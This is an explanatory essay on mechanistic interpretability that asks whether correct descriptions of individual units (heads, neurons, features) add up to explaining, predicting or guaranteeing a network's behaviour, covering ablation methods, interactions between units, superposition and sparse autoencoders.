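# Does understanding individual units add up to understanding a neural network's behaviour?

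## What counts as a unit, and three things "understanding a network" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs score well on examples, and the people who ran it usually cannot say how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out, and its mechanistic branch studies the network's internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

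Much of the interest in this work comes from AI safety. The reasoning is that if researchers understood all the parts of a system, they would know how it behaves and could tell whether it is safe to use. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies take this link between understanding and safety for granted, though it remains largely untested. Part of the trouble is that "understanding" can mean several things. For example, a person may be able to explain why a network gave a certain answer yesterday without knowing what it will answer tomorrow.

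### A transformer in outline

Almost all current language models are transformers. Given a piece of text, a transformer computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The result is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later step reads from and adds to.

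The stream then passes through a series of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector, computed from the stream there, with "key" vectors computed from the stream at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more content the head copies from that key's position. The MLP works within a single position and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative sums into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

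Before each of these parts reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, one more normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Since every part adds to the stream and none overwrites it, the final vector is a sum:

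$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $L$ is the number of layers, and the two terms in the bracket are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $\ell$ added to the stream. This sum makes transformers attractive to anyone who wants to study parts, because one can nearly read off a single head's contribution to a single logit. The reading is not exact because the last normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream. Barez and colleagues point out that, for any one input, this rescales all the contributions by the same factor, which is a minor problem. The bigger problem is that the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 8 reads a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 7, so different outputs from those layers would have changed its own term.

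### Units, features and circuits

A unit is any part of a network that has its own description. Some units, such as attention heads, neurons and single weights, are built into the architecture. Researchers have to find others, called features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input, as opposed to its fixed weights) that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Features became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A common tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

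A circuit is a set of units and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described one that has since become a standard test case. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They concluded that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, a second group uses that signal to reduce a third group's attention to "John", and the third group copies the remaining name to the output.

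### Interfering with a unit

A description like that is a hypothesis, and the standard way to test it is ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution, running the rest of the network, and seeing what changes. The change is usually measured by the logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another, here "Mary" minus "John". This measure ignores anything that raises both logits equally. It also suits the network's additive structure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the same addition of 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

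Removing a contribution is complicated because something has to replace it. In a made-up example using the sentence about the store, head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference and the rest of the network adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for "Mary".

- **Zero ablation** sets head A's output to zero. That leaves 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1.
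- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over many similar sentences with other names. If that average happens to contribute 0.3, the difference comes to 1.8, or 6 to 1.
- **Resample ablation** substitutes the head's output from a run on another input. Suppose that input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John" and the head contributes −2.0. The logit difference falls to −0.5, and "John" is now ahead by about 1.6 to 1.

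So the measured effect of one head on one sentence is 2.0, 1.7 or 4.0, depending on what replaced it. None of these figures is wrong. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later units may rely on the head's usual average output. Mean ablation erases what varies from sentence to sentence (which name) and keeps what stays constant (that there is a name). Activation patching, which substitutes activations from a chosen input, is more selective still. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher who wants to know where a network handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so any change in the output has to do with the landmark.

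The arithmetic above was easy because it counted only head A's direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later units. The total effect also includes what passes through later units, and those units may amplify the loss or partly make up for it.

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their 26-head circuit at once, except the MLPs. Over 100,000 sentences, the intact network had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the ablated network kept 87% of it. By the standards of the field, this was a detailed and well-tested account of a real behaviour.

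### Explaining, predicting, guaranteeing

It explained outputs the researchers had already observed. Explaining, in this sense, means identifying which units produced an output and how. Ablation is good evidence for such an explanation, within limits that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*. An ablation shows that changing a unit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the unit is the only mechanism for the behaviour or that the finding holds for other prompts.

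Predicting is more demanding, because a person must use the explanation to say in advance what the network will do on an input nobody has tried. This is the scientific sense of "prediction"; in machine learning the word often just means a network's output. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as using knowledge of mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps people forecast the network's behaviour on held-out inputs, by subtracting the success rate of people who never saw the explanation from that of people who did. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), interpretability researchers usually check whether they can predict the effect of an intervention, and rarely whether they can predict outputs on new data.

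A guarantee is a justified claim that, across a stated range of inputs, the network will never do a certain harmful thing, or will do it at most at a stated rate. Forecasts of the network's behaviour can be right on a thousand new inputs, and the network can still cause a disaster on the next one. A guarantee rules that out for every input in its range, unless it allows for a failure rate.

The circuit for names shows how much these goals differ. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences on which the three-step rule, taken literally, should fail. One kind describes the trip to the store, then says that Mary was happy, then has John give a drink. This repeats both names, so discarding every repeated name leaves none. Another kind mentions Mary three times and John twice, so a rule that suppresses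 the most repeated name should output "John". They averaged the logit difference over 200 sentences of each kind, for the whole network and for the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

| Names in the sentence | What the rule implies | Logit difference, whole network | Logit difference, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | no answer | 2.12 | 2.72 |
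| Mary three times, John twice | John | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The network kept preferring "Mary" throughout, ranking it above "John" about 89% of the time even when both names were repeated. Running the circuit by itself doesn't predict the network's behaviour any better, because the circuit's preference for "Mary" stays strong while the network's weakens. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation, which averages out everything outside the circuit and so also cuts the path from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats.

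The explanation did correctly predict the direction of one change. Wang and colleagues tested sentences with both names repeated because their account implied that these would make the network err more often. The network favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead of the extra "Mary", the rate was only 0.4%. But the rule could not predict which name the network would favour, or how strongly, and Wang and colleagues said that they did not fully understand the mechanism at work in these sentences.

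A guarantee is even further off, as the original sentences are enough to show. The three-step rule is always right on them, but the network puts "John" first in 0.7% of them, and the rule doesn't indicate which.

### What a correct description of every unit leaves out

Even with a correct description of every unit in a network, each goal requires something more. Explaining a given output requires knowing which units mattered on that input and how their effects combined. Prediction also requires that the descriptions stay correct on inputs that weren't used to write them, and that a person or program can work out from them what the units will do together. A guarantee further requires a limit on the error the descriptions could cause anywhere in the range of inputs it covers, because any readable description is approximate.

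A network's weights determine every output, so they give a complete and correct description of it as soon as training ends. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from this point and add that nobody they know feels they grasp how such a network works. The weights allow perfect prediction in the sense that one can run the network and see what it does. But each run covers only one input, and it produces the output that someone might have wanted to prevent. Running the network on every possible input is infeasible outside toy cases, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens.

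The question is whether short descriptions of the parts can replace running the network. For some tasks, there is a short description of how to play well. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules to play without ever losing. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad, human-like abilities resemble Go, because most of what these networks have learned is miscellaneous facts about a complicated world. This conjecture is about whole networks, so a single behaviour or kind of failure might still have a short description.

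The replacement works in at least one tiny network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives the networks' exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. Each network's single attention head gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Using part of that explanation, Gross and colleagues proved that accuracy was at least 95.3% on average across the networks, with roughly four million times less computation than running every input. The guaranteed figure is lower than the true one because a shorter proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. When they relied more heavily on the explanation, in a proof that needed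 about sixteen times less computation still, the accuracy they could guarantee dropped to 70%, although the networks' actual accuracy had not changed.

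## When the effects of parts add up and when they interact

Researchers usually test units one at a time, because testing every combination would take far too long. To describe the whole network, they then have to combine the results, and the simplest way is to add them. Adding gives the right answer only if the effect of removing several units together equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

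Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, usually the logit difference, and let $S$ be a set of units. The effect of removing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = m(\text{clean}) - m(S \text{ removed})$$

where "clean" refers to the intact network. A positive effect means that the units in $S$ were supporting the behaviour, and a negative effect means that they were working against it. For two units A and B, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate tests miss:

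$$I(A,B) = \Delta(AB) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

The interaction is also the amount by which B's absence changes the effect of removing A, because $\Delta(AB) - \Delta(B)$ is the effect of removing A from a network that has already lost B. If the interaction is zero, removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present.

### Four ways to combine two units

Suppose a network outputs 1 when unit A or unit B is active, and both are active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both takes the output to 0. If the network instead outputs 1 only when both units are active, removing either one takes the output to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The table compares these two cases with two in which the contributions add.

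| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of +5 and −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the OR case, a researcher who tests single units will conclude that neither matters, though the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. In the AND case, the single effects sum to 2, though the output can fall by only 1. The last row has no interaction, but it can mislead a researcher who starts by removing both units. The output doesn't change, so the units seem to have no effect, yet on an input that activates only one of them, the output would shift by 5.

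The last column starts from a network that has lost both units and puts A back. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to work out what methods for finding circuits overlook. Most of these methods corrupt parts of a normal run and keep the parts that matter ("noising"), while "denoising" starts from a corrupted run and restores normal activations. Chen and colleagues show that both recover every connection in a sum, but only noising recovers every connection in an AND, and only denoising recovers every connection in an OR. Running both therefore shows whether a connection belongs to an AND, an OR or a sum.

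A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour also drops all but one branch of each OR, because one branch is enough. In the language models that Chen and colleagues examined, OR combinations typically linked backup paths for the same function, which is one way a network can keep working after an ablation. AND combinations often linked paths with different functions that were all necessary.

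Testing units one at a time and in pairs can miss interactions among three or more. If any one of three units is enough to produce the output, removing one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three eliminates the output. Ruling out every such case requires testing every subset, and $n$ units have $2^n$ subsets. The 26 heads of the circuit for names have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

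The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a network chooses between two tokens, and units A and B each add 2 to the logit difference while nothing else contributes. Removing one unit lowers the difference from 4 to 2, and removing both lowers it to 0, so there is no interaction in logits. Removing one unit lowers the right token's probability from 98% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. The single effects are about 10 percentage points each and the joint effect is 48, so the interaction is 28 points, all of it from converting logits into probabilities.

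### Where a transformer adds and where it multiplies

Every part adds to the residual stream, so the direct effects of two heads on a logit add up if the final normalisation's divisor stays the same. Interactions arise when a later part of the network takes the stream as input.

Normalisation is one source of interactions between units, because the number it divides by depends on every unit's output. Suppose unit A writes 3 in the direction of the right answer, and unit B writes 4 at right angles to it. The combined vector has length 5, so A's contribution after normalisation is 0.6. Without B, the length is 3 and A's contribution is 1. Removing B therefore strengthens the answer, even though B's output had no component in that direction. In a real network, one unit rarely makes up so much of the stream, so removing a single unit usually has only a small effect of this kind. The effect can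 grow when researchers remove many units at once.

An attention head scores an earlier position by multiplying a query by a key (strictly, by summing products over many dimensions). If unit A supplies the 2 in the query and unit B supplies the 2 in the key, the score is 4, and removing A, B or both lowers it by 4, as in the AND case. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, so a head that loses its best match shifts its attention to other positions and copies something else from there.

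Neurons can compute both AND and OR on inputs that are 0 or 1. A neuron that adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. For OR, a second neuron adds the same inputs without subtracting 1, and the first neuron's output is subtracted from the second's. The result is 1 when either or both inputs are 1. Many current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the stream, pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the results. If one unit feeds the first sum and another feeds the second, the effect of each depends on the other, as with a query and a key.

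The architecture allows both additive and non-additive behaviour, and which of them a network uses depends on what it learned. A head's depth is a rough guide to which to expect. The output of a head in the last layer passes through little besides one MLP and a normalisation, whereas every later layer can use what a head in the first layer writes.

### When it is safe to study parts separately

Scientists in other fields faced this problem long before transformers existed. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a condition under which studying interacting parts separately still works reasonably well. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Walls that insulate well but imperfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, after a few hours those in any one room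 will be about equally warm, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Heat flows quickly only between cubicles in the same room, and slowly or not at all between other pairs. Over a short period, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. A neural network would be nearly decomposable if its units fell into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Researchers could then study one group at a time and summarise its influence on the rest in a few numbers.

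Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he thought that many systems in nature do. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only a little work each time. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex systems that evolve from stable pieces appear much sooner than those that don't, so most of the ones we see have such pieces.

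This argument probably does not carry over to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and no part of the network has to be stable on its own before the rest is finished. A trained network might still be nearly decomposable, but the watchmaker argument gives little reason to assume it.

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, took up a stricter question: when is a property of a whole nothing more than the sum of its parts? The answer has four conditions:

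- The property stays the same if the parts trade places or if equivalent parts replace them.
- Adding or taking away parts changes only the amount of the property.
- Dividing the system into groups of parts and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing it.

Mass meets all four, but volume does not, since salt water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. In a later article, Wimsatt uses a chain of amplifiers to show how easily a property can seem to qualify. The total amplification is the product of the individual ones, so the order doesn't matter, and on a logarithmic scale such as decibels the contributions add. But this holds only when the amplifiers are in a single row. In a network with parallel branches, some swaps change the total. The result also assumes perfect amplifiers, and real ones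 distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so the order matters even in a single row. Wimsatt warns that researchers often find a property that is roughly additive under special conditions and later forget the conditions. For ablation studies, the conditions include the prompts, the replacement values and the choice of units.

Most behaviours of a transformer do not meet the first condition. Swapping two heads in the same layer changes nothing, because they read the same residual stream and their outputs are summed. But swapping a head from layer 8 with one from layer 3 would give both heads different input from what they were trained on.

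### A processor with every transistor known

Interactions may be a problem even when knowledge of the parts is complete. Jonas and Kording (2017) examined such a case in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Their simulation reproduced all 3,510 of its transistors and every connection between them, and they used it to run the start of three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

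In one experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors, it made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

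The small cases above help explain why the experiment revealed so little. Removing any one of the 1,560 transistors has the largest possible effect on every game, as in the AND case, which shows only that the processor needs all of them. The 1,565 transistors without an effect might be unused at this stage of the games, or they might have backups, and removing one transistor at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities. Looking at pairs did not help much either. Among 64 transistors whose switching Jonas and Kording recorded, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch together.

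Engineers understand this processor completely. They describe it in terms of registers, adders and logic gates, and they know how each of these turns inputs into outputs. Removing the transistors one by one failed to reveal that description. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instruction the processor was carrying out at each moment, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for them.

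Interpretability researchers are better placed because they can choose inputs that isolate one behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences about Mary and John, and can measure a graded quantity such as the logit difference rather than whether a game starts. But nobody has an engineer's diagram of a language model to compare the results with.

### Parts plus wiring

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that much of the work on explaining AI systems does not explain the system as a whole. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers pick a suitable method for each situation, such as highlighting which features of a loan application led to a refusal. Such methods can answer individual questions, but even many of these answers together don't show how the system works overall. Kästner and Crook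 think safety requires this overall understanding because it allows people to anticipate behaviour on new inputs.

One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this, and knowing that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

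This argument is about explaining individual decisions, but a similar one applies to units. A catalogue with a correct entry for every neuron could still leave out how the neurons work together. Kästner and Crook also offer a reply. They recommend mechanistic interpretability because, as they understand it, it describes both the components and their organisation. Their main example is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, which Chris Olah and colleagues traced through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Units that respond to small striped patterns feed units that respond to lines, which feed units that respond to curves. One of the researchers then built a new curve detector by setting its weights by hand according to this description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This tested the description of how the units are connected as well as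 the descriptions of the units themselves.

A whole can be more than the sum of its parts in this sense and still be explained by those parts and how they are connected. Wimsatt gives the example of an electronic oscillator made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of the parts oscillates by itself, but a simple theory gives the frequency and strength of the oscillation from their properties and connections.

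It is less clear whether a trained network is enough like an oscillator. Wimsatt borrows a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins between composed systems and evolved ones. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, one can fully specify each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to identify the relevant parts. A neural network has features of both. Each neuron's arithmetic is completely specified, as in a circuit diagram, but its role developed during training along with the roles of all the others. A researcher who describes a neuron as "detecting curves" is describing its role.

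The reply is therefore right that parts and wiring can be enough, as they are for the curve detector. But someone still has to work out the consequences of the wiring. This takes a single equation for the oscillator and may take an enormous calculation for a language model. Simon made this point about complex systems in general when he wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". The size of the calculation depends on how strongly the units interact.

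### Answers that no single head can flip

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) provides one measurement, from five models that answer questions about images. The researchers showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models often answered "blue". For each model, the researchers selected the pictures for which it correctly answered both "red" to this question and "blue" when asked about the strawberry in the picture.

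They then patched activations between runs with the two questions to find the attention heads responsible for the answer "red", and identified 8 to 24 in each model. Setting the outputs of all these heads to zero at the last token changed the answer from the usual colour to the pictured one in 68% to 96% of cases. When the question was about the pictured colour, only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers changed.

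Single heads gave very different results from one model to another.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the whole group | 68.4% of 212 | 95.9% of 121 |
| Answers flipped by removing the most influential head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

A researcher who removed one head at a time would find most of the relevant cases in PaliGemma 3B but miss most of them in Qwen-VL 7B, even though both models did the same task.

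The figures for Qwen-VL 7B could arise without any interaction between heads, even though they look like the OR case. The answer flips only when the leading logit falls behind. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 5 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.4 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 4.6, while removing all of them produces a deficit of 3.4. Only removing many heads flips the answer, yet their effects on the logits add up exactly. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing single heads shrank the lead by 0.2 to 1.7, which would not happen if every head had a perfect backup. Since they removed heads either singly or all together, their results can't show how much of the pattern comes from small contributions adding up and how much from heads compensating for one another.

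There is some reason to expect interactions here. In every model, a few late heads write the colour itself into the residual stream. Most of the other heads in the group write nothing recognisable as a colour, and Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these heads control which information reaches the later heads. Their effects therefore pass through other units, where the multiplications described above can make them interact.

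### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

To tell whether the effects of neurons add up or interact, researchers have to measure subsets between single neurons and the full group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". That demonstration doesn't establish whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

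In the first experiment, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly for how much removing them hurt performance, and then removed every subset of them by setting the neurons to zero. Removing all 12 reduced the model's margin (the logit difference between the right and wrong options) by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effect of each subset nearly perfectly (slope 1.00, $R^2$ = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. The same neurons mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

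Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carry information about the particular city. Replacing their activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The activations were almost the same whatever the question was, typically deviating by 0.12 from averages of around 2.5 in size. The model relies on the neurons for this nearly constant signal. Additivity made it possible to predict the results of 4,096 different removals without knowing anything about how the model chooses between Paris and Stockholm.

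The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, each only on questions it answered correctly. This time, Yavuz copied in the activations that the 12 neurons had when the model answered the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then favoured the intermediate answer, here "Simba", over the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with random neurons never had this result. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin.

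| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of actual effects against summed single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| $R^2$ of the additive prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with a noticeable interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Questions where separate subsets each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

On average, then, a subset had about four fifths of the summed effects of its individual neurons. This is compatible with the third row, in which only about 1% of pairs interact, because a group can clearly fail a test for additivity even when every pair in it passes. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so a 20% shortfall spread evenly over them would come to only 0.3% of the total per pair. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it came to at least 5% of the whole group's effect.

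The last row counts the questions for which at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Such subsets can exist even when the neurons don't back each other up. Suppose 12 neurons each have an effect of 1 and their effects add perfectly. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one, though Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results. How indispensable a group of neurons appears therefore depends partly on how confident the model was to begin with.

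The additive model did fairly well in both experiments, but the way Yavuz chose the neurons favours it. In each group of 12, six had the largest measured effects when changed alone, and the other six had the next-largest effects by a gradient-based estimate, which also considers one neuron at a time. Two neurons in an OR combination each have no effect when changed alone, and Chen and colleagues found that gradient estimates of this kind miss such combinations entirely. Yavuz's method would probably have left out such pairs.

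## Which parts to describe: neurons, features or weights

The experiments so far examined attention heads, neurons or transistors because the designers had already divided the systems into these parts. Such divisions may not help us understand the system, just as transistors did not help with understanding the processor. The information behind a neural network's output may end up in one neuron or in a pattern across thousands.

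Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. In one of their examples, from the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the cells that individually responded to details of a task and could still read those details from the combined activity of the remaining cells.

### Three features in two neurons

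In a distributed representation, each property of the input corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Such a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call it polysemantic. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. They explained this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

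The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so the three features point 120 degrees apart. Feature A sets the neurons' activations to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87), and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network reads off a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

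| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its reading is correct, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the false readings for B and C. When A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together. Describing either neuron by a single feature would be wrong, because one responds to all three features and the other responds to B and C with opposite signs.

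Interference is milder in a large network. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example. The space has room for far more than 768 directions that overlap this little. But the overlaps accumulate, and if 40 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with one reading is typically about 0.23.

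A polysemantic neuron does not prove that there is superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several other possible causes, and the simplest is a rotation. If two features are perpendicular to each other but each lies at 45 degrees to both neurons, each neuron responds to both features, yet the features don't interfere and can be separated cleanly along their own directions.

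### Selective neurons were not the important ones

Before superposition became the standard explanation, there was already evidence that easily described neurons might be a poor guide to a network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers and scored how strongly each neuron preferred one class of image:

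$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest average activity for any class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity across all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In the two larger networks, which were convolutional, Morcos and colleagues scored whole feature maps (the outputs of one filter across the image) instead of single neurons.

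They then set these units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, selective units were no more important than the rest.

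Removing one unit at a time can miss the importance of units that back each other up, as in the OR case. When other researchers removed several units together, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed the conflicting results on relying on single-unit ablations. These ablations also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. In a different experiment, a term added to the training objective discouraged selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks could do without selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse.

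These image classifiers predate large language models, and selectivity for a class is only one way for a neuron to be understandable. Still, the results show that someone can correctly describe what a neuron responds to without knowing whether the network depends on it.

### What a sparse autoencoder keeps and loses

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, a researcher could try to recover the directions. In the two-neuron example, a researcher can work out from the activations (0.5, 0.87) that A and B are both fully active, if they know that at least one of the three features is off. A sparse autoencoder relies on a similar assumption, that only a few of the features in its dictionary are active at a time.

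The autoencoder has two steps. Given an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and keeps most feature strengths at zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, usually with a penalty for using many features. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards, mainly from the texts on which each feature is active.

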